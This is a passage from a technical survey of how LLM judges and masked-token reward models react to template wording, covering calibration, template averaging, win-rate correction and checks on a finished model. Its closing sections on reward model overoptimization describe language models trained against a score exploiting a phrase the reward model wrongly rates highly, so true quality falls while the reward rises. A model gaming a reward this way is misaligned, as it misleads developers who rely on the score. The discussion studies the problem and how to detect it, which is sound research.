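Prompted judges sometimes contradict themselves even when nothing changes, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also repeated each prompt word for word. They subtracted this repeat agreement from the agreement between the two wordings. With two possible answers, the result has a simple form. Suppose that a judge picks response A with probability $p$ under one wording and $q$ under the other. The expected difference is

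$$\underbrace{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}_{\text{different wordings}} \;-\; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[p^2 + (1-p)^2 + q^2 + (1-q)^2\big]}_{\text{same wording}} = -(p - q)^2.$$

The difference is zero if the wording has no effect, and negative otherwise. Nearly all the judges ran at temperature zero, which makes a model give its most probable answer. Most values of $p$ and $q$ were therefore close to 0 or 1, so the loss of agreement is roughly the share of verdicts that the wording changed.

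| Task | Possible answers | Judges included | Average loss of agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1 |
| Truth of a statement | Yes, No | 24 | 5.7 |
| Better of two responses | A, B | 20 | 4.5 |
| More relevant of two passages | A, B | 24 | 3.4 |

The averages leave out judges that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time on a task. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat 2 points as the smallest loss that matters in practice, a limit they set after seeing the first judge's results. Models from one company share data and methods, so the seven from Alibaba are not independent evidence. When the analysis allows for this, only the losses on coherence and truth are clearly above 2 points. The loss on response pairs falls just short of the statistical standard.

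Choosing between responses is the task closest to TinyRM's. The loss of 4.5 points on this task means that rewording changed about one verdict in 22. Losses ranged from 13.1 points for Llama 4 Scout to almost nothing for Gemma 4 31B, which was also the most accurate judge on this task, at 89.2%. However, a judge can be stable without being accurate if it gives the same wrong verdicts however the question is worded.

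Most of the large loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. They note that the two-answer tasks may instead understate the effect of wording, because a judge's probability for "A" can fall a lot without changing its answer.

A change in wording can matter for a reward model even when the verdict stays the same. If a new wording moves the probability of "Yes" from 0.65 to 0.85, a developer who uses that probability as the reward in reinforcement learning gets a different reward. If the shift differs between responses, it can also change which of 16 candidates is selected in best-of-N sampling.

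Larger judges weren't consistently more stable. For the Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the losses were 6.0, 4.2 and 4.4 points on true-or-false statements, and 3.2, 0.4 and 3.6 points on relevance. This is a reason not to assume that a masked model would be unstable just because it is small, but all of these judges are at least 20 times the size of ModernBERT-Large.

Random variation in a judge's answers can hide the effect of wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 a second time through an agent harness, a program that passed it items in batches of 50 and didn't let them set the temperature. On coherence, the judge's agreement with itself fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, yet it looked more robust to rewording, because the measured loss from rewording shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points. A masked reward model avoids this problem because it doesn't sample and returns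 the same log-odds each time, apart from rounding.

The benchmark changes wording and layout together. In the relevance task, the search query starts 9% of the way into one template and 46% of the way into another, so a changed verdict could be due to either the words or their order. Nobody outside the project checked that the templates in each pair ask for the same judgement. Bellibatlu and colleagues did check that no template reverses the question. They withdrew an earlier version in which one template asked whether a text contained errors, so "Yes" meant the opposite of what it meant elsewhere, and judges that answered both questions correctly seemed to contradict themselves.

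### A test with closer pairs

Yagubyan found a much larger effect with two of the instructions given to the OpenAI judges. One began "You are an impartial judge", and the other asked for "a fair and unbiased evaluator" and added step-by-step instructions. Two judges each compared one pair of answers for each of ten questions, 20 times with each instruction. The majority verdict differed between the two instructions in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question.

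Random variation probably explains only a small part of this. Yagubyan estimates that a majority of 20 trials differs from a majority of 50 about 3% of the time, so chance alone might change about one verdict in the 20. But 5 out of 20 is a rough figure, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 47%, and even that interval is too narrow because both judges saw the same ten questions. The step-by-step instructions also change how a judge works, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a paraphrase.

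A likely reason for the gap between 25% here and 4.5 points in JudgeSense is the choice of pairs. Yagubyan deliberately used answers of similar quality, whereas JudgeSense used pairs with a clear human majority, and the raters were unanimous on about three quarters of them. Even if the typical shift in log-odds were the same in both experiments, the closer pairs would produce more changed verdicts.

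In best-of-N sampling, developers use a reward model to choose among one language model's responses to the same prompt, so many of the candidates are about equally good. A test on pairs with an obvious winner would therefore underestimate how often the question's wording determines which response the user receives. The choice of response matters least, though, when the candidates really are equally good.

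### Rewording the user's question

A typical reward model has no judging instruction for a developer to reword, but its input includes the user's question. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied that question for ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They started with "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, which is about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

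Replacing "greatest" with "best" changed the scores little, and the two sets were highly correlated in all ten models. Replacing it with "worst" changed the scores a great deal, as it should, but didn't simply reverse them. Many tokens scored low on both the "greatest" and "worst" questions, which is reasonable because a fragment of computer code, for example, answers neither. A few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored high on both.

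The models' scores also distinguished more finely among words that matched the tone of the question. For questions about the best thing, the scores of nine of the ten models varied more with how positive a positive word was than with how negative a negative word was. For questions about the worst thing, the average pattern reversed, but only five models showed this. Christian and colleagues compare this to a known effect in people, who pay more attention to good features when choosing an option and to bad features when rejecting one.

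The researchers suspect that asking human raters to pick the better response, never the worse one, makes reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses. Their experiment doesn't test this because it varies the question in the input, not the training data. It also uses one-word answers, which reward models are rarely given.

If a masked-token reward model applied the criterion in its template as intended, changing "The better option is choice [MASK]" to "The worse option is choice [MASK]" would swap the probabilities of "0" and "1". The results for "best" and "worst" are a reason to doubt that this happens automatically, but they come from models that score one answer at a time, and models that compare two responses could behave differently.

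### Is the sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers read the models' answers. They gave seven language models questions from six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. The templates differed in their instructions and in details such as whether the options were lettered or numbered.

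Two ways of scoring multiple-choice questions were compared. The first took the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer. The second let the model answer freely, and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decided whether the answer matched the correct one.

For some models, the template mattered much more when Hua and colleagues used option probabilities than when they used free answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% with option probabilities, depending on the template. The standard deviation over the 12 templates was 28 points, compared with about half a point with free answers.

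They also ranked four open models by accuracy under each template and measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning identical rankings:

| Benchmark | Option probabilities | Free answers |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The rankings became more stable on all three benchmarks, but agreement on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, is still low at 0.50. Some of the remaining disagreement could be chance, since small changes can reorder models that are about equally accurate.

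Hua and colleagues also had people check whether Gemma 2's free answers were right under all 12 templates, using 50 questions from each benchmark. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues conclude from this that the template has minimal impact. That seems too generous for GPQA Diamond, where whether the answer was right depended on the template for 24 of the 50 questions.

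Scoring explains much of the sensitivity in these tests, but not all of it. It probably matters because a chatbot doesn't normally begin its answer with a bare letter. Suppose it would start with "The" 97% of the time, "A" 0.09% of the time and "B" 0.06% of the time. Comparing only the two letters gives A a probability of 60%, even though the model might have written "The better response is B". A small change in the template can then reverse the order of the two tiny probabilities without affecting what the model would have written.

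This argument counts against a judge whose verdict is the probability of one token, because that is the readout Hua and colleagues found unreliable. They could call the instability an artefact because the model's own text contained a better answer. A masked reward model produces no such text, so its label-word probabilities are the verdict and their instability affects the user directly.

Training should remove much of this problem, however. Hua and colleagues tested models that had not been trained on these templates. TinyRM's loss penalizes any probability given to words other than "0" and "1", so after training those two words should receive nearly all of it. Comparing their probabilities then reflects what the model learned from the preference pairs, rather than a choice between two words it would never have used.

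The results on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, also suggest that a simple readout can be stable if it fits the task. The automatic scorer was a program that recognises equivalent ways of writing an answer. The agreement between rankings was 0.96 with either the program or the Gemini judge.

Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that the solution in *Flaw or Artifact?* relies on a judge, which can also be sensitive to wording. Gemini's task as judge was fairly easy, since it received the correct answer and only had to check for a match. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but they didn't paraphrase the judge's instruction.

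JudgeSense has some scoring artefacts too, because it counts unreadable answers as disagreements. On the relevance task, 33% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers were unreadable with one group of wordings and 12% with the other. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't treat this result as evidence about wording, and the average doesn't include it. Unreadable answers were rare for most judges on the response pairs, so they can't explain all of the 4.5-point loss.

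### Applying this to masked reward models

The results on swapped label words, moved masks and irrelevant instructions come mainly from masked models, but those models classified film reviews or sentence pairs. The counts of changed verdicts come from next-token models that were not trained on their template. None of these researchers reworded the question for a masked reward model and counted the changed verdicts, so any figure for TinyRM or ESFP-RM has to be extrapolated from one of these two groups of models.

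The classification experiments are the better guide to TinyRM, which has the same kind of encoder, trains on its own template, and has far more labelled pairs than the datasets on which label words made a difference. If the developer chooses the template before training, paraphrasing it or using "A" and "B" instead of "0" and "1" probably has little effect on accuracy. Changing the wording after training is riskier. The 4.5 points from JudgeSense are a poor estimate of that effect because those judges had learned to follow instructions in many forms, whereas each TinyRM specialist trained with a single prefix.

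Without fine-tuning, ESFP-RM is more like a prompted judge. It hasn't been trained on labelled pairs that could correct a bad starting point, so its verdict depends on what the model already associates with "Yes" and "No" at the masked position in that template. The classification experiments suggest that label words matter most here, and *Flaw or Artifact?* shows how unstable a comparison of option probabilities can be without training.

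ESFP-RM's question is whether an answer "is correct", which only loosely matches what people prefer. This mismatch is also a bigger problem without fine-tuning, which can teach a model that "correct" means "preferred". Otherwise the model has only the ordinary meaning of the word to rely on.

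## Choosing, correcting and checking a template

The practical approach is to write several templates, measure their accuracy on labelled pairs, and keep the best one or combine them, because a developer can't tell from reading two wordings which will be more accurate.

### Writing the candidates

All the candidate templates should state the same criterion. If one is about which response is more correct and another is about which is more helpful, choosing between them means choosing between reward models with different purposes. Besides ruling out reversed questions, Bellibatlu and colleagues used an automatic audit to confirm that the two JudgeSense templates in each pair require answers from the same set, use the vocabulary of their task, and aren't near copies. A person still has to decide whether the two templates require the same judgement.

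*Few-Shot Text Generation with Pattern-Exploiting Training* (2020) requires each label word to be a single token. The safest way to check this is to run the tokenizer on the whole sentence with the label word filled in. Many tokenizers treat a word after a space as a different token from the same word without one, and some words are a single token only when a space comes before them. A developer who looks up the wrong version would read the probability of a token that hardly ever fits the gap.

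The labelled pairs then need to be split into separate sets for training, choosing a template and the final test. Pairs that share a prompt should go in the same set, because otherwise a model could do well on the test by remembering the prompt. If the reward model is to be fine-tuned, each candidate template needs its own training run.

### How many pairs the choice needs

An accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ pairs has a standard error of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. For a template that is right on 80% of pairs, the error is 4.0 percentage points with 100 pairs and 1.3 with 1,000.

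Comparing two templates on the same pairs is somewhat more precise, because the difference in accuracy depends only on the pairs where they disagree. If they disagree on a share $d$ of the pairs and are about equally accurate, the standard error of the difference is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$. The last two rows of this table assume that any two templates disagree on 10% of pairs.

| | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
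|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one template's accuracy | 4.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 95% confidence interval around 80% | 72 to 88% | 77.5 to 82.5% |
| Standard error of the difference between two templates | 3.2 points | 1.0 point |
| Average luck of the best of ten equally good templates | 3.4 points | 1.1 points |

A 2-point lead is therefore almost no evidence that a template is better with 100 pairs, and is only just distinguishable from chance with 1,000. The final test needs separate pairs because, as the last row shows, the winning template would look 3.4 points better than it is if it were tested on the same 100 pairs used to choose it.

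Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, measured how poorly template selection can work with only five labelled examples. They tested nine next-token models, with 82 million to 175 billion parameters, on 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born, with an average of 12 question wordings for each. To score a wording, they put four of the examples into the input and measured how well the model predicted the answer to the fifth, leaving out each example in turn.

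The wordings they chose this way were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones, which a developer can identify only with many more labels. For most of the models, the chosen wording had only about a 56% chance of beating an average one. Choosing a wording this way also had about a 27% chance of lowering accuracy by around 13 points. Five examples is an extreme case, and recalling facts is a different task from judging responses, but the sampling errors in the table suggest that 100 pairs are also too few to tell good paraphrases apart.

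Perez and colleagues also argue that labels used to select a template count as training data, since the developer could have trained on them instead. A team with 50,000 preference pairs can easily set aside 1,000 for selection. A team with 300 would probably do better to pick a sensible template without testing alternatives and train on nearly all the pairs, or to average several templates.

### Correcting a lean towards one label word

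A model that hasn't been trained on the template may be biased towards one label word whatever the input. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) attribute part of this bias to how common each word is in the pretraining text. On a test with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". With one film-review prompt, it gave "Positive" too much probability, and raising the threshold for that label from 0.50 to 0.68 would have made it 94% accurate.

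Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures the lean with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". The developer divides each label word's probability by the probability it received for the empty input, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that "Yes" has a probability of 0.70 for the empty input and 0.65 for a real response. The corrected probability is

$$P'(\text{Yes}) = \frac{0.65/0.70}{0.65/0.70 + 0.35/0.30} = \frac{0.929}{0.929 + 1.167} \approx 0.44.$$

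The verdict changes from "Yes" to "No", because the response got less support than an input with nothing in it. In log-odds, the correction is a subtraction:

$$\log\frac{0.65}{0.35} - \log\frac{0.70}{0.30} \approx 0.62 - 0.85 = -0.23.$$

The correction subtracts the same 0.85 from the log-odds of every response, so it doesn't change the order of separately scored responses. A response at 0.80 falls to 0.63 and still ranks above the one that fell to 0.44. The correction can change whether a response passes a filter, but not which of 16 candidates wins in best-of-N sampling. If the developer empties only the response and keeps the user's prompt, the amount subtracted differs between prompts. The order within each prompt still stays the same, but comparisons across prompts can change.

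Running a pairwise template with "N/A" in both response slots estimates the model's position bias, and subtracting this estimate can change which response wins. Swapping the order of the responses is better if the developer can run the model the extra time this requires, because it measures the bias on the actual responses.

Zhao and colleagues found large but uneven gains from the correction. With no examples in the input, it raised the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on film reviews from 57.2% to 71.4%. The largest GPT-3 gained 30 points on news topics and nothing on RTE, a sentence-pair task. The gain also depended on the empty input. In another film-review test, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input and 79.4% with "the man." Zhao and colleagues therefore averaged the probabilities from "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string. They tested only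 GPT-2 and GPT-3. In a masked model, using "[MASK]" as an empty input would add a second gap to the template.

An empty input isn't always neutral, either. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) gave PaLM 2 the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaced both the question and the sentence, the model leaned towards a positive verdict, apparently because the two texts matched. The opposite can happen in a pointwise reward template that pairs a real question with "N/A" as the answer. A low probability of "Yes" would then be correct, because "N/A" is a bad answer, and adjusting for it would make the reward model too lenient.

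Zhou and colleagues average over real inputs instead of using empty ones. With two label words, their method amounts to subtracting a batch's average log-odds from each response's log-odds. This needs no extra readings, but it centres the batch on the threshold. If 95% of the responses are acceptable, many good ones will fall below it. With a few hundred labelled responses, the developer can choose the threshold that gives the best accuracy on them.

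A fine-tuned reward model should need little correction for a constant bias towards "Yes". This bias raises the training loss, so training on equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" labels should remove most of it. The correction matters more for ESFP-RM without fine-tuning, provided the developer uses its scores as pass-or-fail verdicts.

### Averaging over templates

A developer who can't identify the best template can use all of them. For each label, Schick and Schütze average the scores from the different templates' models. With two label words, this means averaging the log-odds. If three templates give log-odds of 0.9, −0.3 and 0.6, the average is 0.4, or a probability of 0.60. Schick and Schütze also tried weighting each template by its accuracy on the training examples before training, and found no clear difference from equal weights.

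As described earlier, PET then distils the average into one model by training it on the labels that the group gives to unlabelled text. These labels are probabilities, which Schick and Schütze soften by dividing the scores by 2 before the softmax. Log-odds of 2 then become a label of 0.73 instead of 0.88. The final model thus learns how close each case was as well as which label won. With 10 labelled examples, the accuracies were:

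| | Restaurant reviews | News topics | Question topics | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst single template | 39.6 | 82.1 | 50.2 | 36.4 |
| Best single template | 52.4 | 85.0 | 63.6 | 40.2 |
| Average of all templates | 51.7 | 87.0 | 62.8 | 40.6 |
| Distilled model | 52.9 | 87.5 | 63.8 | 41.8 |

Averaging across templates mainly protects against choosing a bad one. On restaurant reviews and question topics, the average was slightly below the best template but 12 to 13 points above the worst. Distillation added another 0.5 to 1.2 points. Not all of the gain comes from using different wordings, because Schick and Schütze also trained three models per template with different random seeds, and averaging over seeds alone usually helps a little. For news topics, the six templates gave a group of 18 models.

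In an iterative version, the models label training data for one another over several rounds, each with five times as much data as the last. This raised accuracy from 52.9% to 57.6% on restaurant reviews and from 63.8% to 70.7% on question topics. Going straight to the largest dataset worked less well, probably because the early models mislabel too many examples.

A pairwise reward model that uses four templates in both orders needs eight readings per comparison. If each template has its own fine-tuned model, the service also has to keep four models in memory. With distillation, the four templates are used only to label training data for a single model, and the service then runs that model with one template. A chatbot can write as many unlabelled pairs as the developer wants, and labelling 100,000 of them would take 800,000 readings. At about a trillion operations per reading, that is less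 than 1% of the estimated computation needed to label TinyRM's training data with a 70B judge.

Averaging removes only errors that differ between templates. If all four wordings lead the model to score longer responses higher, their average scores will have the same bias, and the final model will learn it through distillation.

### Checking the finished model

A single accuracy figure can hide most of the faults that matter in use, so a finished model needs several separate checks.

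| Check | What the developer does | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | Rewords the question and keeps the responses | More than a few percent of verdicts change |
| Order | Swaps the two responses | Many verdicts reverse, or one slot wins far more than half the time |
| Domains | Measures accuracy on chat, code, maths and safety separately | A good average hides a domain near 50% |
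| Calibration | Groups verdicts by probability and measures accuracy in each group | Verdicts with a probability of 0.95 are right only 80% of the time |
| Length | Separates pairs in which people preferred the longer response from those in which they preferred the shorter one | Accuracy is high on the former and near or below 50% on the latter |
| Unfamiliar responses | Has people label pairs from the chatbot now in use | Accuracy is well below that on the original test |

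Since a masked model doesn't sample, any disagreement in the paraphrase check comes from the wording. The check matters most if other people will write their own questions for the model. If the service always uses the training template, a poor result is only a sign that the model relies heavily on that exact wording.

The calibration check tests whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right. Despite the name, it has little to do with contextual calibration. If verdicts with a probability of 0.95 are right 80% of the time, their log-odds are about twice as large as they should be (2.94 instead of 1.39), and the developer can divide all log-odds by 2.1. This correction doesn't change any verdict, but it matters if the service passes close verdicts to a larger judge or uses the probability as a reward.

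Length is worth checking separately because people often prefer longer answers. In the human votes behind JudgeSense's response pairs, people chose the longer response in roughly 70% of usable comparisons, so a model that always picked the longer response would score about 70% on similar data. A reward model that was right on 90% of the pairs in which people preferred the longer response, but on only 50% of the others, would have an overall accuracy of 78% on such data, even though it did no better than chance when the shorter response was the preferred one.

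Small models may be especially prone to this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

The test set can also be flawed. In the withdrawn first version of JudgeSense, the correct candidate came first in every pair, so a judge that always answered "A" would have looked perfect. When Bellibatlu and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark, a step meant to balance the lengths introduced a difference in difficulty instead. An easy precaution is to score a few crude rules on the same test, such as always picking the longer response or the one that shares more words with the prompt. If a crude rule does nearly as well as the reward model, the test provides little evidence about the model's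 judgement.

### Correcting a measured win rate

Developers also use judges to measure progress, for example by counting how often a new chatbot beats the old one, but the judge's errors distort this count. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The paper uses it to estimate the share of correct responses, but the same arithmetic applies to the share of wins.

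Let $\theta$ be the true win rate of the new chatbot. Let $q_1$ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of true wins that it counts as wins, and $q_0$ its specificity, the share of true losses that it counts as losses. The expected measured rate $p$ and the corrected estimate are

$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta), \qquad \hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Suppose the judge prefers the new chatbot in 60% of 1,000 comparisons. On another 200 comparisons labelled by people, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. The corrected win rate is $(0.60 + 0.70 - 1)/0.60 = 50\%$, so the apparent lead comes entirely from the judge's bias towards the new chatbot. This bias could arise if the new chatbot writes longer answers. If sensitivity and specificity were both 80%, the same 60% would correspond to a true win rate of 67%, because equal error rates move the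 measured win rate towards 50%.

The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one, since the developer has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ too. If the 200 human labels include $m_1$ wins and $m_0$ losses, the variance with $n$ machine verdicts is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)/n + (1-\hat\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)/m_0 + \hat\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)/m_1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}.$$

With 100 wins and 100 losses, the standard error in the example is 5.2 points, and even unlimited machine verdicts would only reduce it to 4.6. The 200 human labels could have measured the win rate directly with a standard error of 3.5 points, so this judge adds nothing to a single evaluation. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 95% would reduce the standard error to 2.5 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues describe the conditions under which the corrected estimate beats human labels alone.

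The developer can reuse the 200 labels to evaluate later chatbots, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Both will probably change if a chatbot has been trained against that judge. Training removes the bad responses that the judge catches and keeps the ones it rates as good, so the judge's specificity on the remaining responses goes down.

### When a language model trains against the score

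The same process explains how a reward model can rank fixed responses well and still fail once it supplies the reward. Suppose that one response in 10,000 contains a phrase that the reward model wrongly scores above everything else. A test with 1,000 pairs will probably include no examples, so the measured accuracy is unaffected. Best-of-16 sampling would select a response with the phrase for about 0.16% of prompts, but best-of-10,000 would do so for 63%. Reinforcement learning can make the phrase common, because training makes it more likely each time it appears.

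Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this failure systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used labels from a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used the smaller models either to select among a language model's responses or to train the language model. The large model's score, which they call the gold score, showed whether the responses were really improving.

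The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's own score went on rising. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ for the distance from the original language model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. For best-of-N sampling, $D_{\text{KL}} = \log N - (N-1)/N$, and the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $N \approx 150$, with a gold score of 1.00. Sixteen responses already give 0.90, while 60,000 give only 0.66. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed it at 60,000, which is good evidence that it isn't just a curve fitted after the fact.

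Random error in the scores can't explain the fall in the gold score. If a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with half the variance of the quality, a response that scores 3 points above average is on average 2 points better. Choosing higher scores would then still improve quality, but by less than the scores rise. For the gold score to fall, the errors must follow a different pattern among extreme responses, as with the phrase in the example.

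Reward models reached higher gold scores when they were larger or trained on more data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but going through the same data four times instead of once didn't help. In reinforcement learning, a penalty on the distance from the original model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings.

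Later work found the same rise and fall in other settings. In the 2024 study of training without a separate reward model, the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted win rates judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse, so removing one known bias doesn't make a score safe to optimise.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much improvement a given number of preference pairs can support. In their model, the true quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on $D_{\text{KL}}$, the average gain $\Delta$ over the original language model satisfies

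$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is now the share of all responses that would be relevant to a given prompt. The data limit has a simple origin. $M$ comparisons provide information about at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the best of $n$ normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average.

The limit grows slowly. If $p$ is 1, going from 30,000 pairs to 300,000 raises it by only about 10%. More data also justifies stronger optimisation. In best-of-N sampling, $K$ is roughly $\log N - 1$, so ten times as many pairs support about ten times as many candidates. Sixteen candidates correspond to a $K$ of only 1.8. With TinyRM's 42,100 safety pairs, the data term would be larger than that even if only one response in 1,000 were relevant to a prompt. This is mildly reassuring for best-of-16 sampling, although the formula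 only gives a ceiling on the gain, and a small model may not get near it.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70B reward model. They then selected from up to 8,192 responses per prompt and recorded the highest gold score. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. Growth was similar when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

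These experiments used no human labels and didn't train the language model. The alternative to best-of-N only reweighted responses that the original model had generated, so it couldn't produce the new kinds of text that reinforcement learning can. The reward models in both the 2022 and 2026 experiments were next-token models with a new head that outputs one score. Pan tested TinyRM only on fixed pairs, so it is unknown how far responses can be optimised against a masked reward model before they get worse.

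A developer can check whether a chatbot has been over-trained against the reward model by having people compare the selected responses with ordinary ones at several strengths, such as $N = 4$, 16, 64 and 256, or at several points during reinforcement learning. A reward that keeps rising while the human win rate levels off or falls is a warning sign. The developer can then go back to the last setting that still helped, have people label pairs of responses from the over-trained chatbot, and add them to the reward model's training data, so that the next version learns from responses this one scored too highly.
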